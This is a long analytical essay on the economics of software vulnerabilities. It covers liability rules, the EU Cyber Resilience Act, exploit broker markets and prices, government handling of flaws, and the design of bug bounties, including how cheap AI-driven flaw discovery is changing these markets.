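Strict liability works in the total-effort example because A would buy the fourth unit if it had to cover B's losses as well as its own. Varian shows that strict liability fails in the weakest-link case because B expects full compensation and makes no effort, which makes A's effort useless. A negligence rule that requires three units from each firm solves this problem.

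Patching requires the maker to write a fix and the user to install it. If makers had to compensate users in full for losses from attacks, users would have less reason to install fixes. A negligence rule could instead require makers to release fixes, and users to install them, within a reasonable time. Courts would have to decide what is reasonable, which is hard when AI scanning has gone from exceptional to fairly cheap within a year. If courts judged a maker by the flaws it knew about, its lawyers might well advise it not to look for more.

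### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security duties for makers in advance and enforces them with fines. Its opening recital gives two reasons that resemble the economists' argument: products have too many flaws and too few updates, which adds costs for users and society, and buyers lack the information to choose secure ones. The Act covers software and connected devices that businesses supply in the EU. It mostly excludes websites that people use only through a browser, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

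The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. Makers don't have to report flaws that nobody has attacked, so the number of reports should grow with attacks and not with AI discoveries. This keeps the burden manageable but also means the duty does nothing to speed up fixes before an attack.

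Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers must not put products on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must then fix flaws "without delay" in relation to the risk, and supply free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Products sold before the start date are exempt from the main duties unless the maker later modifies them substantially, so millions of older devices will remain exempt for years.

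Because the ban covers only known exploitable flaws, makers have a reason to avoid looking for them. Suppose a maker scans a product with AI a month before launch and finds 200 exploitable flaws. It has to fix them or postpone the launch, while a rival that never looked can start selling. Sorena's *Known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch*, a vendor's summary of the European Commission's advice, explains that the ban applies only at the moment a product goes on the market. After that, the maker has to handle new flaws under the separate repair duties.

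The Act partly removes this advantage by requiring a risk assessment and "effective and regular tests and reviews". A maker that never tests would break the law even if it knew of no flaws. But the Act doesn't mention AI scanning or specify how thorough the tests must be. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, makers should regularly review whether newly discovered flaws or threats call for different tests, according to Addleshaw Goddard. A regulator could use that to argue that a testing plan from 2024 is out of date. But the guidance is not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Nobody will know how strictly authorities interpret the duty until they begin to enforce it.

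Makers that look for flaws may find more than they can fix. According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling*, they do not have to patch every flaw but must assess the risk each one poses. They may also limit fixes to the newest version of a program if users can move to it without extra cost. That could spare commercial makers much of the reworking that Debian's developers did for wolfSSL.

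Another worry was that a security update might count as a substantial modification, which would have discouraged repairs by requiring the maker to treat the repaired product as a new one. Under the final guidance, most updates do not count, but some still might, such as one that adds new connections to the outside world. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed the lower risk of heavy paperwork for routine fixes in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026).

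### How the Act treats open-source developers

Volunteers who publish code without trying to make money from it are not manufacturers under the Act, and neither are people who contribute to somebody else's project. They may accept donations as long as they do not intend to make a profit. wolfSSL is presumably a manufacturer because it sells licences and support. An intermediate category, "open-source software stewards", includes foundations that support code for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but authorities cannot fine them. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that stewards must also report exploited flaws to the extent that they are involved in development.

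The Act places most of the responsibility on companies that build open-source code into their products. These companies must check the components they use, fix flaws in them and report the flaws to the maintainer. If a company writes a patch, it must share the code, so the maintainer receives a fix as well as a report. This addresses the public-good problem because companies can no longer keep their repairs to themselves.

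The duty to report flaws could also add to maintainers' work. If a hundred manufacturers scan the same library with similar models, the maintainer may receive a hundred versions of one report. The guidance lets a manufacturer skip the report if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw, but this is hard to confirm while the flaw is under embargo. The duty also lapses if a component has no maintainer. In a case like FatFs, each company would have to repair its own product, and nobody would have to take over the library. The Act also provides no money for reviewing the incoming patches, though grants to maintainers might.

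### Product liability in Europe and the United States

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, entitles injured people to compensation without having to prove that the maker was careless. It explicitly covers software placed on the market after that date. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The maker is not excused because a criminal exploited the flaw, and it can be liable for failing to supply a security update that would have kept the product safe.

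A maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while it controlled the product. The maker's own knowledge is irrelevant, so it gains nothing by not looking for defects. As AI scanners improve, the defence should become harder to use, because a claimant can point out that an available tool would have found the flaw. The Directive therefore gives makers a better reason to search than the ban on "known" flaws does.

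However, businesses cannot claim under it, and neither can people whose only loss is financial. For example, it does not compensate a company that loses a week's production to extortionists or a customer who loses money to a fake banking site. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds such code into a product is liable for the defects the code causes.

The United States has no comparable federal law on insecure software. Makers usually limit their liability through licence terms, and customers who sue over purely financial losses often fail. The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy (2023) proposed a law that would shift more liability to makers and protect those that followed secure development practices, but Congress has not passed one.

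The federal government puts pressure on some users. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order civilian agencies to install patches. *Policy Pulse* reports that the agency's June 2026 directive replaced fixed deadlines for exploited flaws with a system that considers whether the machine is exposed, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it would do. This makes sense when AI multiplies the number of flaws found but attackers use only a small share. The directive applies only to federal agencies, so private companies can still decide how quickly to patch.

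### Paying or charging users to install patches

Users deciding whether to install a patch may ignore the benefit to others. Suppose installing a patch costs a company $50 in staff time, lowers its own expected losses by $30 and lowers other people's by $40. If the company considers only its own losses, it will not install the patch, even though spending $50 would prevent $70 of expected losses. A rebate of slightly more than $20 would make the patch worth installing for the company, and so would an equally large charge for leaving the machine unpatched.

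Terrence August and Tunay Tunca compared policies for reducing the risk from unpatched software in *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006). In their model, users differ in how much they value a program, and unpatched users put one another at risk. For commercial software, a rebate for patching is best for both society and the maker's profits when patching is expensive and the security risk is high. When either is low, leaving users alone is better. Compulsory patching does worse because it drives away people who value the program less than the trouble of maintaining it. For free software, a tax on use usually works best because it discourages people who gain little from the program and would not patch it.

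Such a tax would be hard to collect on a library that anyone can copy, and few people would know they were using the library. A rebate is more practical for a company that already bills its customers, although the company would also have to pay those who would have patched anyway and check that the patch was installed.

Paying users for each patch they install becomes less attractive as AI finds more flaws. If a program goes from 10 security updates a year to 50, a $20 rebate on each costs $1,000 per customer instead of $200, and most of the money goes towards flaws that attackers would never have used. A maker could instead give a discount to customers who leave automatic updates on. Users would then make one decision, however many flaws AI finds, and they would have less work to do as well as being paid for it. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly requires automatic security updates by default,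 where applicable, with an easy way to opt out, but it doesn't require a discount.

Users are most likely to opt out when a faulty update would be expensive, as it would be for factories and hospitals. They may also wait because a flaw looks unimportant. In May 2026 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint Server, a program for sharing documents within organisations, and judged that attackers were less likely to exploit it. *Policy Pulse* reported that by 1 July attackers were exploiting the flaw and federal agencies had three days to install the patch. A discount for installing updates within a month would have rewarded customers for patching before anyone knew the flaw was important.

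## The market for exploits and proposals to outbid it

An exploit broker may pay much more for a serious flaw than the software maker would, and anyone who could fix it may then never learn of it. Some security researchers have therefore proposed that a government or an international fund outbid all other buyers and get the flaws fixed.

### Three markets for the same flaw

Security firms often divide the market into white, grey and black, as Tenable's *A Look at the Vulnerability-to-Exploit Supply Chain* does. In the white, or defensive, market, software makers and security companies pay for flaws to get them fixed or blocked. In the grey market, brokers buy exploits for governments, whose spies and police use them secretly. The trade is legal in many countries, but nobody tells the software maker about the flaw. In the black market, criminals buy or rent tools for theft and extortion.

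Whether selling an exploit is legal can depend on who sells it and to whom. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components that the company meant to sell only to the US government and its allies, and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Operation Zero claims to resell to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). In February 2026 a US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*), and the US Treasury announced sanctions against Operation Zero the same day (Zero Day, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*).

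### What a broker buys

A broker's customer needs a tool that works on a stranger's phone, whereas a bug report only has to show the maker where the defect is and why it matters. Phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so the tool is usually a chain of exploits that together get through all of them. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning they work without the victim opening or tapping anything. The customer also wants the tool to work every time, because a failed attempt may alert the target. Customers want to be the tool's only owner too, because every other user makes it more likely that somebody notices the flaw.

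A phone exploit also needs maintenance to keep working when the phone updates. Casey Ellis, who founded the bounty platform Bugcrowd, estimates that within 12 to 18 months, this maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined on well-defended products. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) also cites a count by the exploit developer Mark Dowd, in which taking full control of an iPhone required about five components in 2015 and about ten by 2019.

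Exploits are hard to sell honestly, as the security researcher Charlie Miller explained in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007). A buyer who sees how an exploit works no longer needs to pay for it. If the seller demonstrates it on their own computer, the buyer can't tell whether the machine is rigged. If they use the buyer's computer, the buyer can record the attack. An expert may work out where to look from even a vague description. The buyer also has to trust the seller not to quietly sell the flaw again.

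Miller had tried to sell two exploits. One used a flaw in a common Linux program, and a friend with government contacts offered it to several agencies for a 10% cut. One agency offered $10,000. Another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that Miller suspected the price was too low, but it made the deal conditional on the exploit working on a particular version of Linux. Miller handed over the exploit and waited more than two weeks while the agency tested it. Miller grew nervous and published a cryptographic fingerprint of the exploit, which could prove who had it first but didn't guarantee payment. Miller and the agency finally settled on $50,000 without the condition.

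The other sale failed. Miller was trying to sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint that an acquaintance had found. A security company had agreed to pay $12,000, but Miller then learned that Microsoft had patched the flaw 24 days after the acquaintance discovered it. He offered the case as evidence against Rescorla's assumption that such coincidences were rare.

Later contracts dealt with some of this distrust by spreading out payment. In 2013 the Italian spyware company Hacking Team bought an exploit for Adobe Flash, then a common browser add-on, for $45,000. It paid in monthly instalments of 50%, 25% and 25%, according to Ellis's compilation *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which draws on the company's leaked emails.

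Suppose a buyer still owes the seller $50,000 and can stop paying if the maker patches the flaw. A secret second sale would bring in $20,000. If it also made an early patch 50 percentage points more likely, it would cost the seller $25,000 in expected payments, so the seller does better by keeping the promise not to resell. Instalments also make the seller bear part of the risk that somebody else finds the flaw. Williams's contracts with the Russian broker similarly provided for an initial payment and then periodic payments for support. They were worth up to $4 million, of which Williams received $1.3 million.

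### Advertised prices and real ones

Brokers generally kept their prices private until 2015, when Zerodium publicly offered $1 million for a way to hack iPhones, an offer it later halved, according to Fortune (2016). The table shows some of the highest public offers since then. They come from Ellis's compilation, SecurityWeek (*Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*, *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, and its coverage of Operation Zero), SC Magazine's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*, and Red Hot Cyber.

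| Year | Buyer | Advertised maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for an iPhone chain |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million for an iPhone or Android chain |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million for a phone chain |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million for iPhone, $5 million for Android, $3 million for Chrome, and $9 million for a zero-click chain delivered by text message |
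| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $2 million for Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp |

These figures are advertised prices, not completed sales. Ellis estimates that actual payments are 30% to 70% of the advertised maximum, which is difficult to check in such a secretive market. Hacking Team paid $95,000 for exclusive rights to a Windows exploit after the seller had asked for $150,000. Williams received an average of about $162,000 per component, but the components were stolen, so this is weak evidence of what Operation Zero would pay for a complete chain. The advertised prices may also be out of date. Operation Zero's chief executive said that its rivals were probably paying more than their lists showed and hadn't updated them.

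The top rewards vendors pay for reported vulnerabilities have risen too. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top award to $2 million for exploit chains comparable to those in commercial spyware, and bonuses can more than double that, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025). Google pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain, a twelfth of Crowdfense's advertised price.

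Apple and Google pay for exploits so that they can fix the underlying flaws, which means an exploit only has to work once. The finder gets the money, can usually take public credit, and has no further obligations. Someone who sells to a broker has to keep quiet and keep the tool working, and may never receive the later instalments. Suppose a broker pays 40% of a $3 million list price, half of it immediately, and the seller has an even chance of receiving the rest. The seller would receive $900,000 on average, which is still more than three times Google's reward. Software makers may not need to match that sum, because many researchers prefer legal work under their own names, but they shouldn't assume that all researchers do.

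### What criminals buy

Criminals who attack ordinary computers in large numbers have much cheaper options. In *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), Luca Allodi studied a Russian forum where they traded exploits. He spent about six months building a credible false identity to get in, then collected advertisements from July 2010 to April 2017. He included only adverts that identified a flaw by its CVE number, and excluded sellers whom other members had accused of cheating. This left 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software, in 38 packages.

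Packages of exploits that buyers adapted for themselves had a median price of $3,000. Exploit kits, which are servers that try several exploits on each visitor to a web page, rented for a median of $400. The forum had also solved some of Miller's problems. Most sellers used an escrow service, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has the goods, and the administrators punished cheats.

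The flaws in the sample were already public. Half of the new exploits appeared on the forum more than 93 days after the flaw's CVE record, although the delay shrank by about 30% a year. In a preliminary sample of 19 adverts, one offered a zero-day, and Allodi found no sign that anybody had bought it. The security company Symantec had detected large-scale attacks on the flaws targeted by 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale long enough to check. Exploits in expensive packages were less likely to show up in attacks than similar ones in cheap packages, though this correlation does not prove that a higher price would have prevented an attack.

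Allodi observed that the forum's prices were similar to or higher than bug bounties of the time. Google's Chrome rewards were mostly $1,000 or less, compared with about $2,000 for a typical exploit on the forum. But Google pays for a bug once, while a forum seller can sell the same exploit many times and make $20,000 from ten sales at $2,000. Outbidding the forum would also achieve little, because software makers already know about the flaws these exploits use. Installing patches faster would hurt the sellers more.

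More recent evidence suggests that this trade has lasted. Trend Micro, a security company, found continuing demand for n-day exploits in criminal markets between January 2023 and January 2026. Criminals also advertise zero-days. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Russian security firm BI.ZONE examined such adverts from January to October 2026 and found that 32% concerned Microsoft products and 15% WordPress, mostly its add-ons. Some sales closed in under six hours. BI.ZONE offered no independent confirmation that the exploits worked, and *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits* (2024) reports that fraud is common in these markets.

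### What cheap discovery does to prices

AI has already made some expensive exploits much cheaper to produce. In August 2026 XBOW, a company that sells AI security testing, combined three flaws in Chrome into a chain that could run an attacker's code on a Windows computer when the user loaded a web page. XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt directed AI agents that built the chain in six days for about $40,000 in AI charges, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google paid $250,000 for it. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that a team of four would once have needed six to nine months. The six days don't include a lot of earlier preparation, since XBOW had set itself the challenge in January and spent two months on its first Chrome chain.

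The cost of finding one flaw can be far lower. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, also from a security vendor, reports a test on a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that was not in the models' training data. Models could not find the flaw in May 2026, but a model found it for $43 in July and for about $4 in September. Another vendor's digest, Pixee's *A $500K Exploit, Found for $25. Then Weaponized in 72 Hours* (2026), describes a WordPress flaw that AI found for about $25. These costs cover successful searches for single flaws and exclude the work of turning them into a dependable tool.

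Ondrej Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that the best exploits will become more valuable. A flaw that anyone can find with a public model is worth almost nothing to a broker because it isn't exclusive, Vlcek argues, but the flaws that remain hidden are still scarce. Vlcek works at AISLE, which sells AI flaw-finding, and so has an interest in the claim that ordinary models are not enough. As evidence, Vlcek says that top prices rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million "today". But the "today" figures match Crowdfense's list from 2024, so they don't show how the models of 2026 affected the market.

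In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, who all have ties to security companies, make an argument that does not depend on rising prices. They point out that an exploit's price depends not only on what it costs to make, but also on its usefulness, its exclusivity, the legal risk and the alternatives, such as stolen passwords. Automated testing made it cheap to find crashes years ago, yet exploit chains stayed expensive because most crashes are no use to an attacker. This is a good reason not to count every AI finding as a usable exploit. XBOW's chain, which came a few months after the paper, weakens the further assumption that assembling one will stay slow.

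More supply has lowered prices before. Zerodium once cut its offer for one-click iPhone exploit chains from $1.5 million to $1 million and blamed oversupply, according to Ellis. AI could also lower prices by shortening the life of each exploit. Suppose access to a target's phone is worth $100,000 a month to a government. If an exploit has a 5% chance of failing each month, it lasts 20 months on average, and the government should pay up to $2 million for it. If AI helps defenders find flaws faster and the monthly chance of failure rises to 20%, the exploit lasts five months on average and is worth $500,000. But a government that wants continuous access would then have to buy an average of 2.4 exploits a year instead of 0.6.

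Falling prices would therefore not necessarily mean fewer attacks. XBOW also had spare flaws, so when Google turned out to know about one already, the team swapped in another and the exploit chain still worked. A spy agency with these tools could do the same.

### Governments that keep flaws

Governments buy exploits and also find flaws themselves. In 2013 the NSA budgeted $25.1 million for secretly buying flaws, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden and cited in Ellis's compilation.

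The United States government decides whether to disclose each flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board of officials from intelligence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for spying or police work, then decides whether to tell the software's maker. Each year, it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which had gone through the process in an earlier year, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The office did not publish the number they kept secret, so outsiders can't calculate what share they disclosed.

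Contracts can also keep a flaw out of this process. In 2016 the FBI paid the exploit developer Azimuth $900,000 for a way into a dead gunman's iPhone, according to a Washington Post report in Ellis's compilation. The FBI said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review. The 2017 rules also allow exceptions for flaws covered by non-disclosure agreements. A seller who hopes to sell the same method to other police forces has a strong incentive to insist on such an agreement.

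The case for keeping a flaw secret gets weaker as others become more likely to find it. RAND argued in 2017 that governments need to know how much their stockpiles overlap with those of others, and Ellis thinks AI is increasing that overlap.

China gets information about flaws by law instead of buying it. Under a 2021 regulation, makers must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, and researchers may not pass unpublished details abroad, except to the maker. Ellis says these reports flow into a database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Unlike the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the Chinese rule covers flaws that nobody has exploited and that may have no patch, so it gives an intelligence agency a chance to use them first.

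The regulation also requires makers to repair flaws promptly, which may help users, but the government expects to hear about flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, to the American foundation that maintains the library. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

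### Proposals to buy every flaw

In 2013, Stefan Frei and Francisco Artes of the testing company NSS Labs proposed an international programme to buy software flaws for about $150,000 each, more than they thought criminals would pay. Regional centres would check the flaws and pass them to the software makers. Frei and Artes calculated that the programme would cost much less than 1% of the makers' revenue. In a speech at the Black Hat security conference the next year, Dan Geer proposed that the US government corner the market for software flaws by offering ten times any competing bid, then publish everything it bought. Geer was then the security chief of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that serves US intelligence agencies.

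Geer's argument needs four premises:

1. The government can afford to outbid everyone else.
2. Most people who find flaws will sell to it.
3. Publishing a flaw makes it useless to rivals who already have it.
4. Buyers can remove flaws faster than programmers add them.

The government could outbid private companies. *Google and Microsoft can't outbid the US govt* (Cluley, 2012) reports that the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian said the two companies would never win a bidding war with the NSA. But the government would often be bidding against its own intelligence agencies. And a promise to pay ten times any rival bid invites fraud, since a seller could ask a friend to pose as a broker and bid $5 million.

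A fixed price avoids that problem, but the total cost rises with the number of flaws. There were about 5,000 new CVE records in 2013, so buying all of those flaws at $150,000 each would have cost about $750 million. At the same price, the 100,222 records VulnCheck counted by mid-November 2026 would have cost $15 billion, even though attackers will probably use only 1 or 2 percent of them. The price would also attract many more reports. Anthropic's OpenBSD scan found flaws for perhaps a few hundred dollars each in computing, and at $150,000 each, the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects by November would have earned it $763 million. Dishonest programmers could even plant flaws and have an accomplice sell them.

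Chinese researchers would break their country's rules by selling to the US government, and others would refuse for political reasons. Geer argued that the flaws they held back would lose value because someone else would eventually find the same ones with automated tools and sell them, an argument that AI has made more convincing.

Publishing a flaw makes a rival's exploit useless only against users who have installed a fix. Until they do, criminals who didn't know about the flaw can exploit it too. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws it reported, so a programme that bought and published thousands more could easily make people less safe. It would also pay for discovery, which AI has made cheap, but not for the scarce work of producing an accepted fix.

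Geer acknowledged that the plan depends on whether flaws are sparse or dense. Suppose attackers have 20 flaws, drawn at random from those in a product, and the government buys 100. If the product contains 200, the purchase removes about ten of the attackers' flaws. If it contains 20,000, the attackers will probably lose none. Ozment's OpenBSD data suggest that buyers could make progress on an old program, but the Windows tests by Kim and colleagues suggest that even an expensive AI search would leave many flaws behind. Software makers can improve the odds by adding fewer flaws. According to Ellis, Google cut the yearly number of memory-safety flaws, a common and dangerous type, in Android from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024, partly by writing new code in a safer programming language.

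A narrower programme would buy only working exploit chains against products that many people use and whose makers patch quickly. Fairly few flaws matter at this level. Google's analysts counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 seen over the previous four years (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). If a buyer could have identified those 90 in advance, even paying $3 million for each would have cost only $270 million. Requiring a working chain is a crude way to identify them, and it pays people to build exploits that might leak, but it excludes most of the cheap findings that would bankrupt a universal programme.

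Apple's and Google's top rewards already work much like this for their own products. Google released fixes for two of XBOW's three flaws within four weeks of the team finishing its exploit chain, and Chrome downloads updates automatically, although users have to restart the browser. The same money would have bought much less safety if spent on FatFs, which had no responsive maintainer.

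## How bug bounties work and how researchers respond to rewards

Netscape, which made an early web browser, started a bug bounty in 1995, and many large technology companies now have one. In 2025 Google awarded $17 million to more than 700 people, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an economic study of these programmes.

### What a bounty pays for

A software maker that runs a bug bounty publishes its prices, decides whether each report is valid, and pays only the first person to report each flaw. Since July 2024, Google has offered up to $101,010 for flaws in its websites and cloud services that let an outsider run code on its servers. It offers at most $200 for some flaws in its least important applications. Google's staff set the actual payment based on how practical the attack is and how good the report is. According to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio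 and colleagues, 2025), most reports lead to no repair work. Most of the study's researchers work at Google.

When a software maker publishes its prices for flaws, a finder can avoid the trouble Charlie Miller had finding a buyer. But the finder still has to reveal the flaw before the maker pays. Suppose a maker offers $10,000 for severe flaws, but there is a 20% chance it will call this one minor and pay $500. The offer is then worth $8,100 to the finder on average. A maker that often marks flaws down will lose good researchers, so it has some reason to be fair.

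The finder usually must keep the flaw secret until the maker fixes it, and the maker promises not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. However, the maker pays for the report, not the repair. After the first report, flaws in released versions of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, took an average of 81 days to fix, and those in Firefox took 74, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, which uses records up to September 2022.

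### Rising rewards and other markets for flaws

A software maker that sets a fixed reward has to guess what a flaw will cost to find. Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, proposed starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody claims it. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that this is an auction with one buyer and many sellers. In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $250 and rises by $1 an hour (the paper's text has $1 a day, but its sums use hours). After 32 days without a claim, it stands at $1,018, and the maker tells the trade press. Customers then have some evidence that flaws in this product are expensive to find, which a count of published flaws can't give them. This evidence is good only if competent people have been looking and none of them has sold a flaw elsewhere.

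A rising reward also encourages finders to wait. Suppose a tester finds a flaw when the reward is $250 and rising by $24 a day, and the only risk is that someone else reports the same flaw first. If others would find it once a year on average, the tester does best to wait nearly a year, until the reward reaches $8,760. If they would find it once a month on average, the best wait is only 20 days. If AI makes rediscovery more common, reports would therefore come in sooner under this scheme, but users would still be exposed during the wait.

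Ozment also worried that a tester could collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals before the maker released a patch. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if attacks began before the patch. This would punish an honest tester whenever an attacker had found the same flaw independently, so it gets less fair as rediscovery becomes more common. Ozment also suggested that an independent party hold the money and pay it out, since a maker could otherwise end the auction early. Schechter had already proposed that such a party judge the reports. Bounty platforms do some of this work today, but the maker usually still sets the rewards.

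An auction open to all buyers has a more serious problem, because the highest bidder may want the flaw to stay unpatched. In 2007, WabiSabiLabi opened an auction site for software flaws and asked buyers and sellers for passports and bank details. Microsoft's Mark Miller objected that a seller still might not know who was buying, according to Redmond Magazine's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007). WabiSabiLabi's strategic director replied that criminals didn't need the site because they could stay anonymous on the black market.

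*The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (Financial Cryptography, 2006) describes how the security researcher Rainer Böhme compared bounties and auctions with several other arrangements. In a "sharing circle", a company buys reports and passes them to paying subscribers, who can protect themselves before a patch exists. Unlike the exploit brokers in the previous section, these companies sell to defenders. Subscriptions cost more than ten times the price of a report, so most users of the software would not learn of the flaw. Cyber-insurance compensates a company after an attack, and its price can encourage customers to install patches, but it pays nothing to a person who finds a flaw.

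An exploit derivative is a bet on whether a working exploit will exist by a certain date. Danchev (2006) quotes Böhme's example of a contract that pays €100 on 30 June 2006 if there is a way to take over a computer through a particular version of ssh, a program for remote login. If traders will pay €5 for the contract, they think the chance is about 5%. Someone who finds such a flaw can buy contracts at €5 and make €95 on each by revealing it.

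| Arrangement | How a finder earns money | What the price shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounty | By reporting a flaw first | What a report is worth to the maker |
| Rising reward | By reporting a flaw first, preferably not too early | Roughly how hard the next flaw is to find |
| Sharing circle | By selling a report to the company | What subscribers will pay for a warning |
| Exploit derivative | By betting correctly | How likely traders think an exploit is |
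| Cyber-insurance | Not at all | How risky the insurer thinks a customer is |

Böhme preferred derivatives and insurance, and thought derivatives would give the more timely warning. But derivatives are a poor way to get a flaw fixed, because the trader profits when everyone learns that an exploit exists and has no particular reason to tell the maker privately first. *A Trading Market to Incentivize Secure Software* proposes bets on whether a known flaw will be fixed. A company that depends on the software could bet against a fix as insurance, and a developer could take the other side and then write the fix. These bets would at least pay for fixing the flaw, although people would have to discuss it while it was still unpatched in order to trade on it.

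### A contest between researchers and attackers

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models a bug bounty as a race between researchers and attackers. The software maker first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Attackers and expert researchers then each decide how hard to search for a severe flaw. Less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws, which attackers ignore.

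Only the first to find a severe flaw gains anything. A researcher receives the bounty *p* and a boost to their reputation worth *r*, while an attacker gains *W*. Searching twice as hard costs four times as much, and the numbers *c_w* for researchers and *c_b* for attackers show how expensive it is for each. If *K* is the chance that a severe flaw remains at release, the best choices are

researcher's effort = *K*(*p* + *r*) / ((*n* + *m*)*c_w*)

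attacker's effort = *KW* / ((*n* + *m*)*c_b*)

Everyone works less hard in a more crowded race, because each is less likely to win. The bounty appears only in the researcher's formula, so it doesn't discourage attackers from searching. It lowers their chances by making researchers search harder. If there is a flaw to find, the chance that one of the attackers finds it first is

*m*/(*n* + *m*) × [1 + *nK*/((*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)) × (*W*/*c_b* − (*p* + *r*)/*c_w*)]

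In an example with five researchers and five attackers, *K* is 1 and the attackers' gain relative to their costs, *W*/*c_b*, is 6 in the model's arbitrary units. If the researchers' reward relative to their costs is 1, the attackers win 64% of the time. At 6, the two sides are equally likely to win, and at 9, the attackers win 42% of the time.

If searching costs researchers and attackers the same, the reward that is best for the software maker rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar the maker would lose or the attacker would gain from an attack. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of public credit the researcher receives. But the maker counts only its own losses, so if an attack would also cost users $3 million that the maker doesn't bear, it sets the reward $1.5 million lower than if it counted their losses too.

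In the model, a bounty also gives software makers a reason to release earlier, when more flaws remain, so users lose part of the benefit. Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this may not happen in practice, especially if the maker is slow to check reports and deploy fixes.

For private programmes, where the maker chooses whom to invite, the best number of researchers in the model is about half the number of attackers. With ten attackers, the maker would invite about five researchers, because in a larger group each would have too little chance of winning. This assumes the researchers are interchangeable. In the Windows tests described earlier, one AI model often found a flaw that another had missed in the same function, and people probably differ at least as much. A sixth researcher with unusual skills could easily contribute more than is lost because the other five make less effort.

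Gal-Or and colleagues assume that nobody switches between attacking and reporting flaws. The model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* instead lets people who find a flaw either report it or misuse it, so a bounty turns some would-be attackers into reporters. This improves security overall, but those who still prefer to attack may search harder. The paper also finds that government subsidies for bounties can make security spending less efficient, though subsidies and fines for breaches work better together than separately.

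### Whether researchers and attackers want the same flaws

The race model also assumes that both sides are looking for the same severe flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* tests this for two browsers, using 25,358 valid reports on Chromium and 6,066 on Firefox. The reports came from Google's and Mozilla's staff as well as outsiders. The study compares the outsiders' reports with 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited.

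| | Exploited flaws | Outsiders' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium: in a released version | 100% | 78.9% |
| Chromium: high severity | 71.4% | 45.3% |
| Firefox: in a released version | 88.9% | 57.5% |
| Firefox: critical severity | 62.5% | 25.8% |

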